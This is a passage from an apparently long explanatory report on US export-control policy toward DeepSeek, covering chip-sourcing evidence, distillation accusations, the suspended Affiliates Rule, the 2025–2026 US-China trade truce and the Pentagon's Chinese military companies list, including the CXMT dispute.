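This is the strongest public evidence for any of the accusations, but it has two gaps. The traces come from the start of training, so it is only a reasonable inference that DeepSeek also used Blackwell chips for the rest. Assuming it did, DePue estimated that V4-Pro required about 2,000 to 2,500 of the chips for two to three months. More importantly, the weights do not show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them, and DePue did not conclude that anyone had violated export controls. The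 test also cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100, so it does not settle the earlier dispute about V3.

The location matters because DeepSeek could have used Blackwells abroad. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, reported in June that officials were worried about a gap in the rules that might have let Chinese companies acquire the chips through overseas subsidiaries. BIS guidance was meant to close it. How DeepSeek got access to its chips would largely determine whether anyone broke the law:

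| Possible source of the chips | Position under US export rules |
| --- | --- |
| H800s shipped to China before October 2023 | Lawful without a licence |
| H100s shipped to China after the 2022 controls began | Unlawful without a licence |
| Blackwells shipped to DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia | Unlawful without a licence, and no one has reported one |
| Blackwells rented in a foreign data centre before V4's release in April 2026 | Generally lawful for a company that was not on a US blacklist |
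| Blackwells bought by an overseas subsidiary | Needed a licence according to BIS, though officials feared that companies had exploited a gap |

### Distillation

The House committee found in April 2025 that it was "highly likely" DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to build its model. The most detailed complaint came from a competitor, Anthropic, on 23 February 2026. Its statement, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accuses DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Anthropic's Claude models without permission to improve their own. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

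Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000, or roughly 1 percent of the total, to DeepSeek. It says the three companies together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The count alone is weak evidence that DeepSeek owes its success to Claude, though a small number of exchanges can be valuable to a developer and Anthropic may have missed some.

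The company said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions and had traced accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It based its conclusions on account and network records, and in some cases on information from other companies. It did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot test the attribution or the count. It also did not measure how much any DeepSeek model had improved as a result.

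Anthropic also has a stake in the argument, because it competes with the companies it accused and supports export controls on chips. In its statement, Anthropic argues that rapid progress by Chinese developers depends partly on American models, so people are wrong to treat that progress as proof that the controls have failed. Anthropic's stake is a reason to want an independent check, but it does not make the accusation false, and Anthropic was in a better position than almost anyone to see the activity.

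OpenAI made a similar accusation earlier in 2026, warning lawmakers that DeepSeek was targeting its models, according to a June 2026 Reuters article. The article does not give a number of exchanges or describe OpenAI's evidence. The official who discussed Blackwell chips with Reuters in February also thought DeepSeek had probably relied on distillation for its new model, but no supporting evidence was published.

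DeepSeek's known reply concerns an earlier period. According to Tom's Hardware, it had said that it did not intentionally use synthetic data from OpenAI. Much of the text on the internet now comes from chatbots, so a developer collecting web pages can pick up some of OpenAI's output by accident. Accidental collection would not explain 150,000 exchanges with Claude, which someone must have requested.

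The public evidence that distillation is common in China is stronger than the evidence that DeepSeek in particular depends on it. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents, which found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic models on American ones. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with Zhipu's work says that American defences against distillation had helped to delay its next flagship model. If so, distillation was probably saving Zhipu time or money.

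It is less clear whether distillation is theft, as the committee called it. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic describes the technique itself as legitimate, but says the three companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. A breach of contract is not necessarily a crime. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that existing American laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably inadequate against large, coordinated campaigns with state links.

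The Chinese government has mostly objected to the American measures without discussing the alleged conduct behind them. In June 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian urged the US to stop "weaponizing" trade and technology, Global Times reported. The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters in November that politicising these issues would "only stifle global AI advances". These objections do not help establish whether DeepSeek distilled Claude or bought smuggled chips.

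### How the accusations fit the standard for listing

Actively helping the PLA would easily meet the "reasonable cause" standard for listing, and BIS has cited support for China's military modernisation as a reason for listing companies before. If officials had credible records of DeepSeek providing services to a military research institute, they would hardly need the other accusations to list it.

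Military use of a downloaded model would be a weaker basis for listing DeepSeek, because the standard concerns what the listed party does or might do, and DeepSeek offers its open-weight models to everyone. Officials could argue that releasing a powerful model creates a foreseeable risk of military use, but the same argument would apply to every Chinese developer of open-weight models.

The chip accusation fits the criteria for listing more closely, because a risk of export violations is an established ground. An attempt to use shell companies would be enough, even if DeepSeek never received a chip that way. The official refused to say whether the evasion had succeeded, which leaves an important question open, but the committee would not have had to answer it.

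Buying H800s before October 2023 would not show such a risk. Renting Blackwells abroad was generally lawful when DeepSeek trained V4, but the standard does not require lawbreaking, so officials could still have decided that it harmed national security. Suppliers and other governments might find that reasoning less persuasive than proof of smuggling. The committee could not have relied on DePue's findings, which came out about a year after its reported vote.

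Of the accusations against DeepSeek, distillation fits the Entity List criteria least well. The EAR regulate transfers of goods, software and technology, and a company that distils a model receives the model's answers, not its weights. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of breaking its terms of service but did not claim that it had violated the EAR. None of the five examples in section 744.11 resembles this conduct, except perhaps in the general sense of evading a restriction.

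The committee could still rely on the general standard, and the White House has made it easier to argue that distillation meets it. In April 2026 its Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on foreign campaigns to distil American models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* treats the memorandum as part of an emerging government response, and the Center for Data Innovation says it designates such campaigns a national security threat. The committee would then mainly need specific facts tying a company to a campaign, such as the account records Anthropic says it has.

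A listing would still be an indirect remedy. Anthropic already refuses to sell Claude to Chinese companies, and DeepSeek allegedly got access anyway. Anthropic argues that restricting chips would help because distilling at scale also requires advanced chips. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for tougher policies on China, regards distillation as a way around chip controls, since copying an American model can replace some of the work of training one. Both arguments give the Commerce Department a reason to treat distillation as an export control problem.

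### Proposals to list companies for distillation

The government was considering Chinese AI developers for the list before it had a policy on distillation. Axios, a news site, reported in July 2026 that the Commerce Department had considered adding several of them in 2025, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com. The Axios report fits Reuters' account of the committee's work but does not confirm a vote on DeepSeek. The ChinaTechNews.com article wrongly describes the Entity List as a way to block American access to the developers' technology.

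In March 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, proposed using the list specifically against distillation. Its memo recommended considering Entity List additions as well as designations under a 2022 law on the theft of American intellectual property, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a bill in April, with Moolenaar as a co-sponsor, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43-0.

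The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, would require the State Department and other agencies to assess, within 180 days of enactment, which foreign companies had carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models. The State Department would publish a list of the attackers it identified. The President could also freeze their property in the US, a much harsher measure than an export licence requirement.

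Section 5 of the bill would give the head of BIS, working with the other agencies on the End-User Review Committee, 210 days from enactment to obtain a majority vote on whether to add certain attackers to the Entity List. The committee would not have to approve the additions. The section would also cover affiliates owned 50 percent or more by an attacker, and companies that supply fraudulent accounts.

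The bill might not require a vote on DeepSeek for the conduct Anthropic described. The wording is complicated, but section 5 appears to apply only to attacks after the government completes its first assessment, so anything DeepSeek did before February 2026 would not trigger the compulsory vote. The government could still name the company in the assessment or impose sanctions, and the committee could consider DeepSeek under its existing powers, which the bill would leave in place.

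The bill would make it easier to connect distillation with the usual standard for listing. Its opening policy statement calls unauthorised extraction a threat to the "national security and foreign policy interests" of the US, which closely follows the language of section 744.11. But the bill defines an attack broadly. Breaking a contract term that forbids training another model on a model's outputs can be enough, even without false accounts or a large number of requests. The Center for Data Innovation criticised this reliance on terms of service, and in July it was still urging Congress to correct the bill before moving forward.

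Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). In October, Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had listed no developer of open-weight models over distillation. By 20 November, US officials had still not punished any Chinese AI company for it. Anthropic had meanwhile strengthened its defences, and comments by David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, suggested that such measures could reduce the need for the government to intervene.

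Even if Congress passes the bill, it may not prevent another delay like the one Reuters reported. The Entity List provision in section 5 sets a deadline for the committee to vote, but none for BIS to publish the result.

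## The suspended affiliates rule and the trade truce with China

While BIS was reportedly holding back listings to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, the Trump administration publicly suspended a much broader export restriction, the Affiliates Rule, as part of a trade truce. Trump and Xi agreed to the truce on 30 October 2025, and the two governments later extended it to 10 January 2027. Neither government's published account of the original deal mentions a US promise to stop adding Chinese companies to the Entity List.

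### Ownership under the Affiliates Rule

BIS published the Affiliates Rule in the Federal Register (2025) on 30 September, the day after it took effect. Before the rule, a listed company could set up a subsidiary, and suppliers could sell to it without a licence until BIS found and listed it too. BIS wrote that dealing with these tactics took "substantial efforts", and that listed companies could always create more subsidiaries.

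Under the rule, a foreign company faces Entity List restrictions automatically if one or more listed companies own at least 50 percent of it in total, directly or through other companies. BIS took the threshold from the Treasury Department, which has long used it for financial sanctions, so many exporters were already supposed to be checking who owned their customers.

BIS illustrates the rule with four imaginary companies. A and B are on the Entity List, and C and D are not. A owns 35 percent of C and B owns 15 percent, so the rule covers C even though neither owner has a majority. C owns 50 percent of D, so the rule covers D too. Once the rule covers C, all of C's stake in another company counts as if C were on the list. This is why D is covered even though A and B indirectly hold only 25 percent of it, which is 50 percent of C's 50 percent stake.

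The table adds three more companies, E, F and G, to BIS's example. Unlisted investors own the rest of each company.

| Company | Stakes that count | Does the rule cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C | A 35 percent, B 15 percent | Yes, the total is 50 percent |
| D | C 50 percent | Yes, because the rule covers C |
| E | C 49 percent | No, the stake is one point too small |
| F | A 30 percent, C 20 percent | Yes, the total is 50 percent |
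| G | A 10 percent, B 35 percent | No, the total is 45 percent |

A supplier to a company like G has to look more closely at whether the goods might end up with a listed company, because BIS treats a listed owner's significant minority stake as a red flag.

The rule also subjects an affiliate to the strictest terms that apply to any of its listed owners. In BIS's example, A owns 35 percent of C and B owns 15 percent. A's suppliers need a licence for everything subject to the EAR and should expect a refusal, while B's need one only for items on the Commerce Control List and get a case-by-case review. C's suppliers would face A's terms, and BIS notes that this would be true even if the two stakes were reversed.

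Exporters' main difficulty was finding out who owned their customers. The government's combined screening list would no longer show every restricted company. Because liability was strict, the Ohio pump manufacturer could find no match for a Shanghai subsidiary and still break the law by shipping to it, even if the mistake was honest. A supplier that did not know who owned a customer had to find out, apply for a licence or find an exception.

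Under the affiliates rule, the restrictions on a listed company also apply to companies it owns, but not to its owners or sister companies. If BIS had listed DeepSeek while the rule was in force, the rule would have covered any foreign subsidiary at least half owned by DeepSeek, but not High-Flyer, the hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng also controlled. The End-User Review Committee could still have listed High-Flyer separately if it had evidence against the fund.

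Caixin's *Export Rule That Roped in 20,000 Chinese Firms* (2025) indicates the rule's reach in its headline. BIS estimated that suspending the rule for one year would reduce licence applications by only 245. Both figures could be right, because many of the 20,000 companies may buy nothing that is subject to the EAR, and a supplier that expects a refusal has little reason to apply. The number of applications is therefore a poor measure of how much trade the rule would have stopped.

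### Rare earths and the deal of October 2025

On 9 October 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, China announced broad export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that arms, car and chip manufacturers need and whose supply China dominates. On the same day, the Federal Register published BIS's last round of Entity List additions before the long gap. Those additions are unlikely to have prompted the Chinese controls, which must have taken longer than a day to prepare. The Affiliates Rule is a more plausible trigger, but the two countries were also arguing about tariffs and port fees.

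The US then threatened a 100 percent tariff on Chinese imports. This threat and China's power over rare-earth supplies were on the agenda when officials met in Kuala Lumpur in late October, according to *China Suspends Export Controls*, an article by the American law firm Pillsbury. Trump and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea.

MOFCOM, China's Ministry of Commerce, published the terms as a series of exchanges. In one, the US would suspend the Affiliates Rule and China would suspend its 9 October controls, each for a year. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists the same two commitments separately, under Chinese and American actions. American commentators also saw an exchange. *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, by the law firm Wiley, says the US suspension was "in return for" the delay of the Chinese controls, and Bloomberg's *US Delays 50% Sanctions Rule for China’s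 Rare-Earth Reprieve* (2025) makes the same connection in its headline.

The White House claimed more on minerals than MOFCOM confirmed. It said China would also issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users, which would amount to removing controls China had imposed since 2023. MOFCOM's list includes only the measures of 9 October. If the White House account is right, the US gained better access to minerals than it had before the dispute; otherwise, it mainly removed a new threat.

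Under the deal, the US also cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points and kept a further increase on hold until 10 November 2026. China agreed to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028, and to suspend or remove the measures it had taken against American companies since March 2025.

BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule on 10 November 2025, six weeks after it took effect. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) also contained amendments that would restore the rule a year later unless BIS acted again. China's commerce ministry called the suspension an important step and said the two countries would keep discussing what should follow it, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025).

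### Meetings and extensions in 2026

Trump made a state visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026, a month later than first planned. It was the first by an American president since 2017. Mayer Brown's *Trump’s China Visit Will Likely Extend Trade Truce* (2026) reports that the delegation included the secretaries of state, defence and the Treasury. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability".

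They did not announce an extension of the truce. NPR's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) compares the two governments' statements. China said that continuing the truce would benefit both countries, while the US did not say whether it would continue it. When Reuters reported the unpublished listings in June, the truce had less than five months left, and there was no public plan to replace it. An official who wanted to protect the negotiations would still have had a reason to keep DeepSeek off the list after Trump came home.

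On 30 July, China's top trade official told American counterparts that Beijing had "serious concern" about the latest US trade restrictions, according to CNA's *China expresses 'serious concern' over latest US trade restrictions* (2026). Trump and Xi still went ahead with a meeting in Washington. Asia Times (2026) reported in May that Trump had invited Xi to the White House for 24 September.

The two sides agreed in September to extend the arrangement to 10 January 2027, according to the article *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* in the state newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026). The extension added only two months to the original one-year suspension. BIS filed the notice for its part of the extension on 5 November, the day before Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed the truce with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in a video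 call. Kessler signed the notice, which does not mention China or give a reason for the extension.

China announced most of its matching extensions on 9 November. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported another on 24 November, covering some export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

| Country | Suspended measure | New end date |
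| --- | --- | --- |
| US | Affiliates Rule | 10 January 2027 |
| US | Measures against China's shipping and shipbuilding industries | 9 January 2027 |
| China | Additional 24 percent tariff on American goods | Two months from 10 November 2026 |
| China | Special port fees for ships linked to the US | 10 January 2027 |
| China | Export controls on 16 American entities | Two months from 10 November 2026 |
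| China | Restrictions on 11 other American entities | Two months from 10 November 2026 |
| China | Some controls on dual-use exports to the US | 27 January 2027 |

China banned exports of dual-use goods to the 16 American entities in April 2025. While the ban is suspended, Chinese exporters must apply for a licence, which the commerce ministry will grant if they meet its requirements, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). In American terms, that is closer to an Entity List entry with case-by-case review than to removal from the list.

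### No published promise to stop new listings

The truce may have no single agreed text. In November 2025 the American law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* that the two governments had released no official joint text, although their separate accounts were generally consistent. Neither account mentions future additions to the Entity List.

The White House lists four American commitments, covering tariffs, tariff exemptions, the Affiliates Rule and Chinese shipping. None concerns new listings. The omission is more striking because the same document says China was to suspend or remove its retaliatory listings of American companies. The negotiators were evidently willing to write down commitments about such lists when they had agreed on them.

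MOFCOM's account also reports agreement on "the handling of individual cases involving relevant enterprises", without naming the enterprises. This could refer to an understanding about DeepSeek or CXMT, or to almost any other dispute over a company.

On the day BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, it also removed Arrow China Electronics Trading from the Entity List, according to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025). Caixin does not describe the removal as a term of the truce. The company is a subsidiary of the American electronics distributor Arrow, so its removal is a poor guide to how the US would treat a company such as DeepSeek.

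China may have expected US restraint without having been promised it. Wendy Cutler, a former acting deputy US trade representative, said in February 2026 that China had made it "very clear" that it understood stabilisation to mean no more export controls or other restrictive technology measures. Cutler did not expect new controls before Trump's visit. An American official might therefore have thought a listing would endanger the truce, even if nothing in the truce forbade it.

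The US still imposed other restrictions. In June 2026 the Pentagon added several large Chinese companies to its list of Chinese military companies. On 16 November the administration issued new limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, just as Trump was leaving for a meeting with Xi planned for 19 November in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) adds that Trump often makes threats or takes action on technology before such meetings.

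The US is therefore unlikely to have secretly promised to stop all new technology restrictions, unless it was prepared to break that promise. The two governments may have reached a narrower understanding about Entity List entries under China, or American officials may have decided on their own to add none. Either explanation would fit the record, since BIS published no such entries between October 2025 and early December 2026.

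### Other technology measures on hold

Reuters had described a similar pattern four months before its article on DeepSeek. According to The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*, a reprint of the Reuters article from February 2026, the administration had shelved several measures against Chinese technology ahead of Trump's visit:

- a ban on China Telecom's operations in the US;
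- restrictions on selling Chinese equipment to American data centres;
- a ban on domestic sales of routers made by TP-Link, a California company that split from a Chinese one in 2024;
- a ban on the American internet businesses of China Unicom and China Mobile;
- a ban on Chinese electric trucks and buses.

These measures would limit what Chinese companies could sell or operate in the US, while the Entity List limits what they can buy. Two sources said the aim was to protect sensitive American data and prevent sabotage of critical infrastructure. The shelved measures would affect businesses as different as importers of Chinese trucks and suppliers of chips to DeepSeek, which suggests that they were shelved more for diplomatic reasons than because of any weakness in a particular case.

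The article also describes causes other than the truce. Two people said that Kessler had been slow to advance the measures for much of 2025 and had cited the need for support from the White House and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. That was mostly before the truce. TP-Link had also suggested ways to address the government's concerns without a ban, which might have delayed a decision even without the truce. The Commerce Department said it was actively using its powers against national security risks from foreign technology.

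Two sources said that after the October agreement, leadership told staff in the office that deals with foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia". Reuters did not identify the leaders. The instruction is somewhat at odds with the pause in Entity List additions, since BIS also stopped listing companies that supplied Iran and Russia. But it went to one office, and there is no report of a similar instruction to the staff who draft Entity List rules.

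### The case for publishing

Philip Luck of CSIS told Reuters that the Entity List was "like whack-a-mole". A listed company can find or set up another intermediary, which can then buy American goods until BIS adds it to the list too. Luck thought the lack of new listings was probably allowing American technology to reach adversaries who could use it against the US.

BIS had made much the same argument for the Affiliates Rule in September 2025, when it concluded that relying on separate listings for each subsidiary did not adequately protect national security. The rule would have reduced the need for new listings, and new listings could have partly made up for its suspension, but Chinese companies faced neither the rule nor new listings for more than a year after November 2025.

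Kevin Kurland, the former Commerce official, said the absence of listings showed that trade policy was "overshadowing" a critical national security tool. His criticism is stronger because the committee's members could already weigh relations with China before Commerce withheld the listings. The State Department has a vote on the committee, and the legal standard covers foreign policy as well as security.

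One reply is that the President is entitled to weigh trade and security together, and that a vote taken in 2025 may not have accounted for the truce. That would justify asking the committee to reconsider DeepSeek, but it is a weaker reason to leave an approved listing unpublished indefinitely without a public explanation.

The delay may also do less harm than Luck fears, because advanced chips already need a licence for China. For DeepSeek, a listing would mainly have affected less sensitive goods and, until the rules changed in November 2026, its ability to rent American chips abroad. But this argument does not apply to a company that builds military drones from ordinary electronics, because its suppliers may need no licence until BIS lists it.

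### Rare earths as leverage

The best argument for waiting is that listing DeepSeek could harm US security more than it helped. A listing would make it harder for DeepSeek to buy servers and other American goods. But if China responded by cutting off rare earths, it could disrupt American factories that make weapons and chips. Even someone who cared only about national security might therefore leave DeepSeek off the list until the US had other rare earth suppliers.

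The events of October 2025 show that this risk is real. China announced its controls within two weeks of the Affiliates Rule and suspended them after the US agreed to suspend the rule. Cutler said China was willing to use its leverage, and that this "ties the president's hands". The Trump administration was also looking for other sources of critical minerals, and Trump signed agreements on them with Japan, Malaysia and Thailand on the trip that produced the truce. But new mines and processing plants take years to build, so a policy of waiting for them could last much longer than a few months.

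Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, warned that the US was letting Beijing gain new leverage while trying to escape its dependence on Chinese rare earths. He was talking about Chinese technology in American telecoms, data centres and vehicles, so the warning does not apply directly to DeepSeek, but the DeepSeek decision raises a related concern. If China learns that threatening to withhold minerals can stop a listing, it has a strong reason to make the threat again.

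China's likely reaction to a single listing is also uncertain. The Affiliates Rule affected thousands of companies at once, while listing DeepSeek would have affected one, though a famous one. China took countermeasures on 22 June 2026, after the Pentagon expanded its list, but both governments still agreed to extend the truce in September. The US could evidently take some action against prominent Chinese companies without losing the truce. Publishing more than 100 listings in one day would have tested it much more, though BIS could have reduced the risk by publishing them in smaller groups.

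### Unused listings in bargaining

A restriction can be more useful in negotiations before the government imposes it. The US got China to suspend its new mineral controls by suspending for a year a rule that had barely taken effect. It could offer to leave DeepSeek off the list in the same way. Once BIS published the listing, removing DeepSeek would normally require a unanimous vote of the committee, so American negotiators would find removal harder to promise. One of Reuters' sources said in February that the new head of the technology-threats office might revive some of the shelved measures if relations soured, which suggests officials were holding them in reserve.

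But China could bargain over DeepSeek's listing only if it knew the listing was coming. The Affiliates Rule was public and had a date for its return, while the committee's vote was secret until Reuters reported it. American negotiators could have mentioned the listing privately, but no source says they did. If they didn't, holding off on the listing might have kept relations calm but would not have secured anything specific in return.

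Using listings this way also makes them harder to defend as security measures. The government is supposed to list a company because of its conduct, and China's promise to buy soybeans does not change that conduct. If the US trades listings for other concessions, allies may be less willing to enforce them, and Chinese companies may reasonably conclude that lobbying their own government is a better way to avoid a listing than changing their conduct.

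### China's objection to the list

China's government regards the Entity List as an abuse of export controls that stretches national security to hold back Chinese companies. This complaint has some merit because the standard for listing is low and companies don't get a hearing. The US also agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule in a trade deal a month after calling it necessary for national security, which makes it easier for China to argue that the real purpose was economic.

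The complaint would be more persuasive if China did not use similar tools. It has placed American companies on its own export control and "unreliable entity" lists, and it also suspended restrictions as part of the truce. Both governments bargain with their lists, but some entries may still be justified. If DeepSeek did provide services to Chinese military research institutes, for instance, refusing to supply it would be a fairly ordinary use of export controls.

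Hu Qimu, a professor at China's Huaqiao University, told Global Times that export controls had done little to slow China's technological progress and had pushed its companies to rely less on American products. Gao Lingyun of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said that frequent sanctions also raised costs for American companies and consumers. DeepSeek was already promoting Huawei's chips by April 2026, and listing the company could well increase its interest in them.

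China bargained hard to suspend the Affiliates Rule, which would be odd if such restrictions mainly helped its companies. The restrictions probably hurt those companies in the short term and encourage substitutes in the longer term. So a listing does more good for products whose Chinese alternatives are years away than for those where a buyer can switch suppliers within months.

### Limits Congress could set

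Representative Huizenga's distillation bill would reduce the executive branch's discretion by requiring committee votes on certain companies. But he introduced it two months before Reuters reported the unpublished listings, so it was not a response to the delay. It also would not affect the suppliers of Russian drones, for example.

Congress could address the delay more directly by requiring BIS to publish every approved addition within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, unless the President certified that waiting was in the national interest. The President could still protect a negotiation with China, but would have to take responsibility for doing so. A milder alternative would be a confidential report to Congress on approved but unpublished listings, which would let lawmakers question the delay without alerting the companies, which could then stock up on American goods.

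Officials might try to avoid a publication deadline by delaying the vote, but Commerce could not easily do that alone because every committee member has to agree to a postponement.

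## The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and China's response

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon named Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and other large Chinese businesses as Chinese military companies. China responded with countermeasures on 22 June. So the administration took a risk with this list that it was reportedly avoiding with the Entity List. The memory chipmaker CXMT is the closest comparison, because the Pentagon kept it on its list while Commerce reportedly held off adding it to the Entity List.

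### What the Pentagon's list restricts

Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the secretary of defence to publish a list of Chinese military companies at least once a year until the end of 2030. The deputy secretary made the 2026 decisions, according to the Pentagon's Federal Register notice, *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). The Commerce and State departments have no vote on this list, although they do vote on the End-User Review Committee.

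To be listed, a company must operate in the US, directly or indirectly, but it need not make anything for the army. It can qualify through ownership by certain Chinese state bodies or "affiliation" with them. These bodies include the PLA, the industry ministry and the commission that manages the state's shares in large companies. The Pentagon can also list a company as a contributor to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of getting private business and the armed forces to work together. A "Little Giant" award, which the Chinese government gives to promising specialised firms, can alone be enough evidence of such a contribution.

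At first the list did little except damage the listed companies' reputations. Later laws added restrictions, which WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) sets out. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has not been allowed to sign, renew or extend contracts with listed companies or companies they control. From 30 June 2027 it also cannot buy listed companies' products from other sellers. The Pentagon cannot hire contractors whose lobbyists also work for listed companies, which makes it harder for listed companies to find lobbyists.

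Lawyers and commentators disagree about how far the restrictions go. DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026) states that the list creates no prohibitions, which is true of section 1260H but not of the contracting ban that relies on it. Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026), a newsletter article, says the 2027 ban reaches components deep in the supply chain, but WilmerHale points to an exception for products that contain a listed company's components. The ban would therefore stop the Pentagon from buying CXMT memory chips through a distributor, but not from buying a computer with those chips inside.

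None of these rules stops an American supplier from selling to a listed company, which is the whole purpose of an Entity List entry.

| | Entity List | Chinese military companies list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | A majority of the End-User Review Committee | The Defense Department alone |
| Deadline for publishing | None | At least once a year |
| Must the company operate in the US? | No | Yes, directly or indirectly |
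| Main restriction | Suppliers need a licence to sell to the company | The Pentagon cannot buy from the company |
| DeepSeek | Not listed in early December 2026 | Not on the June 2026 list |
| CXMT | Not listed in early December 2026 | On the June 2026 list |

### The June 2026 update

The Pentagon released the new list on 8 June and formally published it two days later. WilmerHale counted 65 additions, of which 17 were companies with their own entries and 48 were subsidiaries of companies already on the list. Besides Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, the 17 included the carmaker NIO, the robot maker Unitree, the drug manufacturer WuXi AppTec and the router maker TP-Link Technologies. DLA Piper put the new total at 188.

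The Pentagon removed ten entities from its list, including Taiji Computer, Anhui Sun Create Electronics and a finance arm of the shipping group COSCO. WilmerHale writes that they did not operate in the US. That may be right, but the notice gives no reason for the removals.

DeepSeek is not in the notice, although four senior Republicans had asked the Pentagon six months earlier to list it. They also named Unitree, WuXi AppTec, the battery maker Gotion and 13 other companies, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar, Crawford Lead Letter Asking Pentagon to List Deepseek, Gotion* (2025). In the letter, posted on the website of the House Select Committee on China (2025), they asked for listings in several industries, including "large-scale AI models". The Pentagon added Unitree and WuXi AppTec but not DeepSeek or Gotion. It did not explain these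 omissions, so it is unclear whether officials considered DeepSeek and rejected it or never considered it.

DeepSeek's absence from the list is a little puzzling because the legal standard is low. O'Keeffe (2026) writes in *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China's biggest companies*, a Bloomberg article published by Fortune, that the Pentagon could in theory justify listing almost any Chinese company with a US presence. In its notice, the Pentagon ties Alibaba to the state commission and the industry ministry but cites no work for the PLA. If DeepSeek provided services to PLA research institutes, as the State Department official told Reuters, the case against it would be considerably stronger than the published case against Alibaba.

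DeepSeek's limited presence in the US might be the obstacle to listing it, because Americans' use of its app and models may not count as operating in the country. However, the Pentagon listed TP-Link Technologies, which O'Keeffe describes as focused on customers in China, rather than the separate California company that sells TP-Link routers to Americans. If that was deliberate, the Pentagon has a broad interpretation of operating "indirectly" in the US.

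### CXMT on one list but not the other

CXMT is China's largest maker of DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and AI servers. Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that the Biden administration was considering adding the company to the Entity List, but BIS left it out when it listed a large group of Chinese chip companies that December. The Pentagon designated CXMT a Chinese military company in January 2025, in Biden's last weeks. According to Reuters' sources, the End-User Review Committee approved it for the Entity List later that year, under Trump.

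On 13 February 2026, the Pentagon posted an updated list without CXMT or Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), another Chinese memory chipmaker, and withdrew it within minutes. *Chinese Company Names Suddenly 'Withdrawn' From Federal US Government List* (Military.com, 2026) notes that this happened a day after reports that the administration had shelved several technology measures against China. With Trump's visit approaching, it was easy to assume that someone had withdrawn the list to please Beijing.

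O'Keeffe's sources gave nearly the opposite explanation. They said Trump's national security officials objected to dropping the two chipmakers because it would wrongly suggest that the US no longer saw them as a threat, and that the coming summit made this worse. The officials also worried about helping the Chinese companies at the expense of their competitors, Micron in the US and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. A senior White House official called the Pentagon to complain, and defence officials rushed to get the list taken down. Chris McGuire, who had worked on Biden's National Security Council, made a similar guess that day, telling Reuters he hoped removing the chipmakers had been an error, according to The Standard's *US withdraws newly updated list of firms allegedly aiding Chinas military*.

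The June list supports O'Keeffe's account. DLA Piper found that it was almost identical to the February list, except that CXMT and YMTC were back on it. If the White House had mainly wanted to avoid offending Beijing, it would more likely have asked the Pentagon to remove Alibaba and BYD.

The published case against CXMT is only one sentence long. It describes the company as directly affiliated with the industry ministry and indirectly affiliated with both the ministry and the state commission. The notice does not link CXMT to the PLA or call it a contributor to military-civil fusion, though it does so for many other companies.

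CXMT sued on 28 August, arguing that it has no connection to the military and that the Pentagon never properly explained why it changed its mind between February and June, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026). It also argues that its chips follow ordinary civilian industry standards, according to the full headline of Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting*. The argument about standards does not really address the Pentagon's case, which rests on CXMT's affiliations rather than on what its chips can do. The complaint about the change of mind looks stronger, since the Pentagon did publish a notice removing the company from the list.

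When the June list came out, WilmerHale could still write that the Pentagon had successfully defended its designations in court. That changed in August:

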